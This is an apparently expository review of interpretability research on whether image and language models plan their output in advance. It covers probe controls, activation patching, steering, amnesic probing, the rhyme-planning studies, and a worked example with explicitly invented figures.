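These controls show that a linear probe can read the layout much more easily from the trained network than from the others. They are weaker evidence that the noisy latent lacks the layout. TRACER and MiDaS were trained on natural images, so they could fail on very noisy inputs even if the layout were present. The VAE probe did poorly on depth even at step 15, when the latent contained everything needed to produce the final image, so its failure at step 5 doesn't show that depth information was missing.

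A fairer control would train a small network directly on the noisy latents, with the same labels. A detector should also run on the preview, which is the model's estimate of the clean picture at a given step. Chen and colleagues instead ran the outside detectors on images decoded from the partly denoised latents, which contain far more noise than the preview at the same step.

They did not compare the probe with an average outline either. Judging by their data, an average outline would probably have been harder to beat than the random copy. When they moved the outlines of objects by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the moved outlines still overlapped the originals with a median Dice coefficient of 0.46, so a clearly misplaced outline can still score above the random copy's 0.30. An average outline would be unlikely to reach 0.84, though, since the objects varied in kind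 and shape, and the probe often captured details such as limbs and chair legs. The probe also applied the same weights at every location, so it could not memorise a central shape unless the hidden states encoded the location.

In an intervention, the researchers changed the activations during the first five steps until the probe predicted the moved outline, then let the model finish the picture. The object in the new picture matched the moved outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. A similar change to the depth map reduced the error from 1.02 to 0.63. Changing the object's position in later steps had little effect. The early activations can therefore influence where the object ends up, whether the model computed its position from the prompt or took it from the starting noise.

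### Recent work on diffusion models

Newer studies use early activations mainly to predict which images will turn out badly. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) predicted final image quality from early signals, and by step 10 its predictions had a rank correlation with the actual quality of 0.79 for FLUX, a recent image model, and 0.76 and 0.72 for two others. Images with low predicted scores often lacked an object from the prompt or showed one with the wrong attributes. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses similar probes after about 20% of the steps, because some activations already show where the objects will be.

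Such predictions can save computing time whatever they are based on. To test whether the activations add information beyond the unfinished image, a researcher would have to score that image with the same quality measure and check whether the probe predicts the final score better. The comparison should include several images from the same prompt, since a prompt with five objects is probably harder for every random start than a prompt with one.

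*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to follow concepts through the denoising steps and cites earlier findings that the coarse structure appears early. Such findings show when information appears, but not whether the hidden states add any information beyond the preview. Few recent studies seem to compare a probe for an image generator's later output with all four controls. The clearest recent examples of matched controls come from related tasks.

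### Camera positions that the probe has not seen

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tests whether eight vision models represent the direction from which a camera views a scene. The models receive existing pictures, with noise added for the diffusion models, so the probe is for scene geometry rather than future output. But the same controls would also suit a probe for a generator's later layout.

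Each of the 48 scenes contained a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. As the camera moved around the spheres, the renderer adjusted the camera's angle and focal length so that their centres always fell on the same two pixels. The spheres' positions in the image therefore did not reveal the direction, though it could still be worked out from their apparent size, the shading, the shadows and the floor.

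Ding compared linear probes on the hidden states with the same kind of probe on the raw input, meaning the tokens before the first block of the network. Another control was a small neural network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. All the predictors learned from cameras on circular paths, and the test used different scenes with cameras on elliptical ones. Some of these cameras were close to a training camera (within coverage) and others were not (outside coverage). The table gives the mean error in degrees, where guessing would give 90:

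| Predictor | Within coverage | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of PixArt-α, a diffusion model | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Hidden states of Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Hidden states of DINOv2, which does not generate images | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Raw input of PixArt-α | 30.6 | – |
| Measurements of objects and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

The raw-input control shows that the network makes the direction much easier to read. Within coverage, however, the measurements alone predicted the direction at least as well as the hidden states did, so a probe could have been using the same visible cues. Outside coverage, the measurements were nearly useless, while probes on seven of the eight models had errors of 6 to 8 degrees. The hidden states therefore contain the direction in a form that works beyond the probe's training cameras, though the models may have seen similar views during their own training.

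The result does not hold for every kind of object. Probes on PixArt-α and DINOv2 failed outside coverage when cylinders replaced the spheres. With scanned household objects, the errors of both PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 exceeded 90 degrees outside coverage. Although the direction could be read from PixArt-α's hidden states, Ding could not control it by changing the corresponding part of them. Changes meant to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees turned the generated view by at most 7 degrees. Only 8 of the 16 test pictures were suitable for this experiment, because the model could not reproduce the others faithfully even without the change.

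A researcher could apply the coverage test to later layout by training a probe on pictures whose main object ends up in the left half, then testing it on pictures whose main object ends up in the right half. The average training picture would poorly predict the layout of the test pictures, so a probe that relied on that average would fail.

### Language models that draw by writing code

A language model can draw without producing image tokens by writing a program that draws. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) used this to look for a layout that exists before the drawing starts. When the model has only read the prompt, there is no canvas from which a probe could decode the layout. The remaining confounds are that the probe could infer the layout from the prompt's wording or predict the average picture.

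The researchers gave eight open models prompts such as "A yellow sun with eight radiating rays on a blue background, centred". The models had 8 to 34 billion parameters and were trained only on text and code. Each model wrote programs that drew on a 24-by-24-pixel canvas, using six commands for shapes such as rectangles and circles. In a separate task, the models reliably turned exact descriptions of shapes into code, so an inability to write the commands is unlikely to explain poor drawings.

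The probe's target is a 6 by 6 grid of cells laid over the canvas, each 4 pixels wide. The value of each cell is the fraction of a model's attempts at the prompt that draw something in it. An earlier version used a single reference drawing for each prompt. But a model's own average over all its attempts, the noise ceiling, predicted that drawing with a score of only 0.688, while the text baseline, which saw only the prompt, reached 0.625. Even a perfect probe could hardly have beaten that baseline. All the reference drawings also came from just two models, so for most models the target was another model's picture.

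The probe was a linear regression on compressed hidden states from one pass over the prompt. The researchers chose the layer, the token position and the other settings using only the training folds. The text baseline was a TF-IDF predictor refitted in every fold. With up to 145 prompts, the hidden states beat this baseline for all eight models. The gain in $R^2$ averaged 0.164 and ranged from 0.130 to 0.205.

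Several further controls worked as they should:

- When the researchers shuffled which hidden states belonged to which prompt, $R^2$ was between −0.036 and 0.002. A probe trained this way can still learn the average grid, so the average picture evidently earns nothing under this scoring.
- A probe on the embedding layer, before the model combines any words, reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.132, close to the text baseline.
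- Prompt length alone gave an $R^2$ of −0.03.

The models' layers predict the coming layout better than word counts do. But TF-IDF captures little of a text's meaning, and a capable reader could also infer from "a house on a hill" that the house will be near the top. The researchers therefore used the other models as stronger baselines, training probes on each model's hidden states to predict every model's layouts. If the hidden states contained a model's own plan, they should predict that model's drawings best. This was true of only one of the eight models, and the average advantage was 0.015.

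For the two strongest large models, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the researchers also split the target into two parts. The shared part is the average grid of the other seven models for the same prompt. The specific part is the model's own grid minus this average. If GLM draws in a cell in 70% of its attempts and the other seven average 40%, the shared part for that cell is 0.4 and the specific part is 0.3.

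The table gives $R^2$ for the text baseline and the probe, along with the noise ceiling, which the researchers estimated by splitting each model's attempts in half:

| Model | Target | Text baseline | Hidden states | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | Own layout | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.955 |
| GLM-4 32B | Shared part | 0.289 | 0.550 | – |
| GLM-4 32B | Specific part | −0.014 | 0.005 | 0.883 |
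| Gemma 2 27B | Own layout | 0.085 | 0.306 | 0.978 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Shared part | 0.293 | 0.573 | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | Specific part | −0.029 | −0.005 | 0.941 |

The probes predicted the shared part well from the hidden states of the prompt, but they could not predict the specific part at all. The high ceilings show that the specific part isn't noise, since GLM and Gemma each have consistent habits that distinguish their drawings from those of other models.

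The probes explain practically none of the variation in the specific part, and reporting only their gain over the text baseline would have hidden this. The gain was 0.019 for GLM and 0.024 for Gemma, and Gemma's would have passed the usual significance test before correction for multiple tests. But both gains start from baselines below zero.

Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that a model encodes the generic layout its prompt implies before it starts drawing, and decides on the particular layout as it draws. This fits the results. A model could draw consistently without a plan, for example by always drawing the background first and then placing the largest shape in the middle.

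But the test could also have missed a specific plan. A probe with 145 examples has little chance of learning a complicated relationship, and the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. Planting an artificial signal of similar complexity in the hidden states would test whether the probe could detect one. The success on the shared part also doesn't show whether the model has a plan beyond understanding the prompt, because a plan common to all eight models, such as putting the sun in the centre, would count as shared.

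### Changing the program halfway through

To see how the models use what they have already drawn, Nedungadi and colleagues changed the code itself. They took 731 programs by GLM and Gemma, cut each one off after the first drawing statement, and continued it in four ways:

- They added nothing.
- They added the statement that the model had originally written next.
- They added the same statement but moved its shape to an area that the original drawing left empty, by a median of 9 pixels.
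- They moved the shape to an area that the model had filled later, by a median of 4 pixels.

The model then completed each version nine times. The moved statement differed from the original only in the digits of its coordinates. An earlier version of the experiment had added a new rectangle instead of moving an existing statement, and 17% to 73% of the continuations got stuck repeating similar rectangles. The repetition would have looked like a response to the picture, but the models were only copying the form of the last line.

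The effect was clearest where the original statement had completed the picture. With this statement unchanged, GLM went on drawing in 43.8% of cases and Gemma in 2.5%. Moving its shape to an empty area raised these figures to 84.6% and 41.2%. The smaller move added only 8 percentage points for GLM and 16 for Gemma. These results exclude programs with comments, because a comment can name the next shape. GLM wrote comments in 21.3% of its programs and Gemma in none.

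The models therefore respond to where shapes are, even though they never see the canvas. Nedungadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models build the picture step by step instead of only carrying out a fixed plan. The result does not distinguish these explanations well. If someone moved the sun to a corner, a model that had planned one in the centre would keep drawing because the centre would still be empty, but a model without a plan might also keep drawing because the picture seemed unfinished.

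The models' continuations would be more informative, since a model with a plan should restore the missing shape. Among continuations with any drawing, Gemma drew in the vacated area more often after the move. GLM did not, and it drew there less often when the picture had been complete. The pixel measurements behind this comparison are also hard to interpret, because moving a shape changes what lies underneath each area. The smaller move is a weak test too, because the new position overlapped the old one by about two thirds.

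The experiment covers only two models, and it changes the text rather than the hidden states. It shows that the code already written influences the rest of the drawing, but it doesn't show that the layout decoded from the prompt does. Testing that would require changing the hidden states while leaving the code unchanged.

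## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that beats every control so far shows only that the hidden states contain useful information that the probe can read. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see what the model then writes. Almost any large change affects the output, so the experiment also needs a control that disturbs the model about as much without changing that information.

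### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. One of Ma and Rui's prompt pairs uses the same line with two endings, "fright" and "fear":

1. The model reads the line ending in "fear", and the researcher saves the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the line break.
2. The model reads the line ending in "fright". At the same layer and token, the researcher replaces the hidden state with the saved one.
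3. The model computes everything that follows as usual and writes the second line.
4. The researcher samples many second lines and counts how many rhyme with "fear".

The matched control is a patch from another run with the same outcome, here a different line that also rhymes with "fright". The model should still rhyme with "fright" after this patch. If it often stops rhyming, the patch is damaging something other than the rhyme. As a second control, a patch from an unrelated sentence shows how often the model rhymes with "fear" by chance.

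Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The usual vector is the difference between two averages, for example over lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick":

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, but this can be too easy to beat, because the hidden states may hardly vary along a random direction. A harder control is to divide the lines into two groups at random, compute the same difference and rescale it to the length of $v$.

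Feature ablation removes one learned feature. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, ablation changes the hidden state $h$ to $h' = h - z_j d_j$. The control removes a random feature that is active on the same token, ideally about as strongly. Hanna and Ameisen changed sets of features to study how a model chooses between "a" and "an". As a control, they changed equal numbers of random features active at the same position.

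Even with a control, a very strong intervention can be impossible to interpret. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) put such cases in a separate "can't say" category in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. In one programming task, they suppressed features for the word "for", which the model was due to write a little later. The word disappeared, but the model also produced invalid code. The prompt also contained "for", so the features might have reflected what the model had read rather than what it was going to write.

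Patching and steering show that changing the hidden state can alter the output, but not that the model depends on that state when nobody intervenes. Ma and Rui acknowledge this limit in their own results. Removing the information tests dependence more directly, but it is harder to do than it seems.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

A common test removes the direction $\hat{w}$ that a probe has found, scaled to length 1:

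$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by trying to remove that information and seeing how much worse the model does. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither a large drop in performance nor the lack of one shows whether the model needed the information, because the information is usually still there.

Suppose a hidden state contains the coming rhyme $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the changed hidden states can read $y$ from the second number. The model's rhymes get worse if it uses the first number and stay the same if it uses the second. Since $y$ is still available in either case, the result shows only which copy the model uses.

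Jiang tested this on small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by close to a third. But a new probe trained after the removal still scored 100%, as the original had before it. Training a new probe takes little extra work, and without it we can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the network needed the information.

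A better test removes directions until no linear probe works. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used it to study which grammatical information BERT needs for predicting words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
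4. Remove all these directions from BERT's hidden states and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal. (In this version of the experiment, it could see the word it had to predict.) The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Property | Probe before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction without them | Word prediction without random directions |
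|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The random control matters most in the first row, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states destroys nearly everything, whichever ones are removed. For broad parts of speech, the difference of 28 points is much better evidence that BERT uses the information. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT relied on the property.

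The removed directions might also contain other information that correlates with the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to BERT and retrained its output layer. Word-prediction accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except the grammatical relation, where it reached only 73.8%. For that property, the removal had evidently removed other information as well.

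Jiang used the same method to reverse several earlier negative results. On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks a running state, removing one direction had reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network design, while removing as many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. For the bracket transformer, the probes' directions and random ones differed much more clearly when fewer were removed. Removing 100 of its 128 dimensions reduced above-chance accuracy by 93% with the probes' directions and 59% with random ones. Removing 32 reduced it by 83% and 4%, respectively.

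The method removes only what a linear probe can read, and in larger pretrained models the probes usually still beat chance after Jiang had removed 256 directions, the preset limit. Removing information at one position also leaves the rest of the text untouched. This matters a great deal for the studies of rhyme, because the model could still attend to the last word of the first line even if every trace of the rhyme were removed from the line break.

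### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the rabbit

The best-known causal evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the central example, which Maar and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues both describe, Haiku continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

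Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also inserted a feature for "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the story, and Haiku ended the line with that word.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. The change at the line break altered both the last word and the words before it, since "like a starving" suits "rabbit" and "a powerful" suits "habit". General damage would be unlikely to produce a fluent line ending in the other word that was already active. But Maar and colleagues note that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot examine. Several groups have since looked for such planning in open models.

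### A strong probe and no effect

Ma and Rui used their ordinary-text experiment as a negative control. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than the unigram model on ordinary text, but they did far better in couplets at the same average distance. So such probes don't succeed at that distance on just any text. The comparison doesn't show that the model has prepared the rhyme, though, because a couplet's first line narrows down the possible rhymes, and ordinary text has no similar constraint.

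They also compared the line break with the first token of the second line. If the rhyme is easier to decode at the line break, the hidden states there contain information about the rhyme that does not simply build up as the text goes on. In Gemma-3, the largest difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest models.

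On this evidence, the largest model of each family looks like a planner. The patching results separate them. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, and patched either the last word of the first line or the line break. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took on the other prompt's rhyme when they patched all layers at once:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
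|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

For the other ten models, the figure at the line break was never above 7%.

When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, only the last word had an effect in early layers. Around layer 30, its influence dropped sharply and that of the line break rose, reaching a rate of 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because the rates for the five pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, and Ma and Rui correctly resampled whole pairs instead of treating the 100 samples as independent. The 0.63 is also the highest rate across 62 layers, but patching all layers, which doesn't require choosing one, gave a similar result.

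Steering led to the same conclusion with more data. Steering at the line break produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's couplets across layers 30 to 40, but had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Ma and Rui report two controls for the last word, replacing its hidden state with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather. The other rhyme almost never appeared. These controls don't directly test the line break, but another one does. Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the parts of an attention step that each bring in their own information from earlier tokens. They recomputed these heads' outputs with only the last word's hidden state changed, then inserted the results at the line break. The other rhyme appeared in 57% of couplets, about 90% of what replacing the whole hidden state had achieved. Random sets of heads had no effect.

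In Gemma-3-27B, then, information about the rhyme passes through the line break to the second line. The experiment did not test whether this information also shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, because Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes. The prompts they list also already contain the first three words of the second line, so the patch could not have changed those words.

The near-zero results for other models also leave open whether those models use the line break. Patching the line break leaves the original last word in place, so the two positions point to different rhymes. Qwen and Llama still rhyme with the last word. They may not use the line break at all, or they may use both positions but give priority to the last word. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by blocking attention from the second line to the last word and checking whether the line break alone is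 enough to produce a rhyme.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models and conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting from 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found an active planning site in only one of their 14 models, Hanna and Ameisen found mostly half of what they call planning, and Nainani and colleagues found none on the carrot couplet. Most of the disagreement comes from where each group intervened and what it counted as success:

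| Study | Models | Place of the intervention | What had to change | Conclusion for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Line break, compared with the last word | The final rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Whichever of the two positions worked better | The final rhyme, and words before it that favour it | All models plan |
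| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Features for sounds, at the end of the first line | The final rhyme, and words before it that suit it better than the original ones | Larger models plan forward but hardly backward |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for a particular later word | That word, the next token and a token in between | No planning on the carrot couplet |

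#### Where the researchers intervened

Maar and colleagues computed a steering vector from 85 first lines for each rhyme, then chose the layer and position with the strongest effect. Steering at the last word worked in all models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, and the two studies agree about the line break for the models they both tested.

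They disagree about what an effect at the last word of the first line shows. In the lower layers, the hidden state at "fright" mostly represents the word "fright". Changing it to "fear" is much like editing the prompt, so any model that can rhyme will then write a different rhyme, even if it does not compute the rhyme until the very end of the second line. An effect at the last word is therefore weak evidence of planning, and for most of the 23 models the case for planning depends on the results at the words in between.

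#### How they tested the words in between

Maar and colleagues tested the words before the rhyme by regeneration. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had built the line towards a rhyme, it should still choose a word with that rhyme more often than chance, which they estimated as the average frequency of the other nine rhymes. All the models did so. Lines that the model had written while steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

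The result shows that the words in between contain a hint of the rhyme, but the hint may appear only just before the rhyme. Steering Gemma2 9B towards "-ain" changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". Once the model has written "sun and", "rain" follows almost automatically, so a model could pass the test by choosing its rhyme two or three words before the end.

A steering vector made from first lines that share a rhyme could also shift the subject of the poem. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about darkness than lines that end in "king" or "ring". The second line will tend to stay on the subject, and "night" is a natural last word for it whether or not the model planned to rhyme. To control for this, a researcher could use first lines on the same subjects for every rhyme.

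Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a moderate success given that the 14B model normally rhymed only 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better, they gave the model either the original line or the changed one, without its last word, and kept the steering on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line.

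This is why they report forward planning without strong backward planning. But their test could easily miss a weak effect, because the steering was still pushing the model towards the new rhyme whatever the line contained. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so a small hint in the words was more likely to show up. Both results could be true of the same model, which may prepare the last few words without building the whole line around the rhyme.

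Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of how Qwen-3 rhymes supports this reading. The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Near its end, certain features become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the sound it has to match. Activating these features early made models above 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two words sooner. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model also had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that was already active while the model was writing "in the".

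#### Words and sounds

Nainani and colleagues used a more specific criterion. They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a particular later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word.

Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both requirements, and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step. The researchers call this improvisation. They did find features for sounds and for the idea of compulsion, which seem to have combined late to select "habit". A model that had selected a sound but not yet a word would fail this test, although Maar and colleagues would count the sound as a plan if the model represented it and it also shaped the line. The result comes from a single couplet, so it is weak evidence about how often Gemma-2-2B plans.

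The same model gave mixed results on programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python writes with the index 1. Just before a comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. Nainani and colleagues classify this as planning. But any change that removed the comma would also have removed the "1", because there is no place for it once the bracket is closed. The case for planning therefore depends on whether the feature represents the coming "1". Suppressing an equally active feature that also promotes the comma, but not "1", would be a good control.

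### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen also studied the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun that the model has not yet written. Here the plan and its result are almost adjacent, whereas in rhymes they are far apart. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as one that leads to "an accountant". The 14B model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a".

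The researchers looked for features that were active just before the article and represented the coming noun. They set these features to zero where the model had been right and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong. Removing them made the model less likely to write a correct "an", and strengthening them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs to know the noun only to choose "an". Removing random features occasionally did some harm, but strengthening them never helped.

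A feature for *accountant* could promote "an" simply because its direction resembles the one that makes the model write "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the other features fixed, and the effect became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, including ones that make the model write the right form of the article. This is the clearest case of backward planning in the open models, but the plan reaches only one word ahead.

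Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models. They asked questions that suggest a particular noun and steered the model towards a noun that takes the other article, for example from "eye" to "heart". The share of answers with "an" fell and the share with "a" rose before the noun appeared. This test is more lenient than requiring the model to choose the right article, because it counts a shift in the shares. That may be why even the smallest models passed it.

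The vector is also confounded. Each pair had one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the difference between them may contain the article as well as the noun. Steering could then change both independently. The matched control would be a pair such as "eye" and "ear", both of which take "an", so steering should change the noun but not the article. If steering also shifted the share of "an", something other than the planned noun would be responsible.

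### Does the end of the prompt determine the whole answer?

Dong and colleagues make a broader claim than any of the rhyme studies. They probe for six properties of the coming answer and conclude that a model has already partly planned its entire answer by the end of the prompt. The probes did better on larger models within the same model family.

Dong and colleagues also asked models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and the fine-tuned models' estimates were only slightly better, although probes could predict the lengths well. So the models could not report the information that the probes read, but they might still have used it while writing. A causal test has to determine whether they did.

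Hanna and Ameisen ran such a test for the animals in an appendix. They took the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked each model to add a sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the answers with one of the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600 examples. A probe with one hidden layer predicted the animal from the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, close to what Dong and colleagues had found. The score was near 0.6 for Qwen-3 8B and 32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen models.

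They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the hidden states of the original prompt's last token with those of the other prompt's last token, at every layer at once. If those hidden states determined the animal, the model should have written the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. In most cases the original animal stayed the same, and it changed to anything else in fewer than 30%.

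Even when a patch produces the other prompt's animal, the match may be accidental. If the patch merely disturbs the model, so that it sometimes switches at random to one of the other three common animals, a third of those switches would produce the other prompt's animal. For instance, if the animal changed in 27% of cases, 9% of cases would match even though the patch transferred no plan. To measure this, a researcher could patch in the last token of a prompt with the same animal as the original and count how often the animal still changes.

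The patch replaced everything at that position, so the negative result doesn't come from choosing the wrong layer or direction. The result is strong evidence that the last token's hidden states do not determine the animal by themselves. A probe can evidently score fairly well using information that has little influence on the outcome.

The model may still have had a plan somewhere else. The original first sentence was still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it while writing. If the story began at a pond, the hidden states of "pond" could lead to a frog whatever the last token contained. The rhyme studies found the same pattern in most models. The rhyme could be decoded at the line break, but the model relied on the last word before it. Patching the tokens of the first sentence as well would not settle the matter, because replacing the whole prompt's hidden states amounts to giving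 the model the other prompt. It would be more useful to patch different groups of tokens separately, at middle layers, to find out which of them carry the choice of animal.

The test also covers only one of the six properties. Answer length might work differently, because the model has to keep track of it throughout the answer and cannot read it from the first sentence. The animal task still counts as response planning under Dong and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a probe's predictions be non-trivial. It does not count under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, at least on this evidence, because changing the supposed plan rarely changed the animal in the intended way.

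## A full check worked through with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a study claims that a sparse-autoencoder feature predicts whether a language model's next paragraph will mention a court case. The researchers took 1,000 contexts, each ending at a paragraph break, and had the model write one more paragraph for each. They recorded whether the feature was active on each context's last token.

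| Feature | Contexts | Court case follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Inactive | 800 | 125 | 15.6% |

A court case is about three times as likely when the feature is active. To express this in bits, the researchers use the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Court cases follow 225 of the 1,000 contexts, so the initial uncertainty is $H(0.225) = 0.769$ bits. Knowing whether the feature is active leaves

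$$0.2\,H(0.5) + 0.8\,H(0.156) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.700 \text{ bits}$$

The raw gain is therefore 0.069 bits.

### The gain disappears

A text that has just discussed the law will probably go on discussing it. To control for this, the researchers split the contexts by whether a legal topic came up in the last 50 tokens:

| Legal topic in the last 50 tokens | Feature active | Feature inactive |
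|---|---|---|
| Yes | 96 of 160 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| No | 4 of 40 (10%) | 71 of 710 (10%) |

Within each row, the feature makes no difference. It looked predictive because 80% of the active contexts had a recent legal topic, compared with 11% of the inactive ones.

A control predictor that knows only the row leaves

$$0.25\,H(0.6) + 0.75\,H(0.1) = 0.25 \times 0.971 + 0.75 \times 0.469 = 0.594 \text{ bits}$$

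Adding the feature leaves the same 0.594 bits because the probabilities in each row don't change, so the conditional gain is zero. The topic alone gains 0.175 bits, more than twice as much as the feature alone.

For simplicity, this calculation fits and scores the probabilities on the same counts, so the gain can never be negative. Even with independent contexts, an irrelevant feature would show a gain of about 0.0014 bits on average in a table of this size. A real audit should score the predictors on held-out documents.

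### A gain that survives the topic control

Suppose one cell of the table were different, with a court case following 16 instead of 4 of the 40 active contexts without a recent legal topic. The rate in that cell would then be 40%, against 10% when the feature is inactive.

The raw gain rises to 0.092 bits, but most of it still comes from the topic. Without the feature, the control has to give all 750 contexts in the second row the same probability, 87/750 or 11.6%. The control leaves 0.631 bits of uncertainty, and adding the feature reduces this to 0.615, so the conditional gain is about 0.016 bits.

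The following table shows where this gain comes from. For each context, the change is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability of what actually happened, divided by the old one:

| Contexts without a recent legal topic | Number | Probability without the feature | Probability with it | Change per context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, court case follows | 16 | 11.6% | 40% | +1.79 | +28.6 |
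| Active, no court case | 24 | 88.4% | 60% | −0.56 | −13.4 |
| Inactive, court case follows | 71 | 11.6% | 10% | −0.21 | −15.2 |
| Inactive, no court case | 639 | 88.4% | 90% | +0.03 | +16.5 |

The total gain is 16.49 bits over 1,000 contexts. The contexts with a recent legal topic contribute nothing, while the 40 active contexts contribute 15.2 bits. The average gain is therefore small mainly because the feature is rarely active without a recent legal topic, but the result also depends on those 40 contexts.

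### Forty contexts from ten documents

How precisely do 40 contexts determine the rate of 40%? The Wilson interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent observations is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 16 of 40, it runs from 26% to 55%, well above the 10% for inactive contexts.

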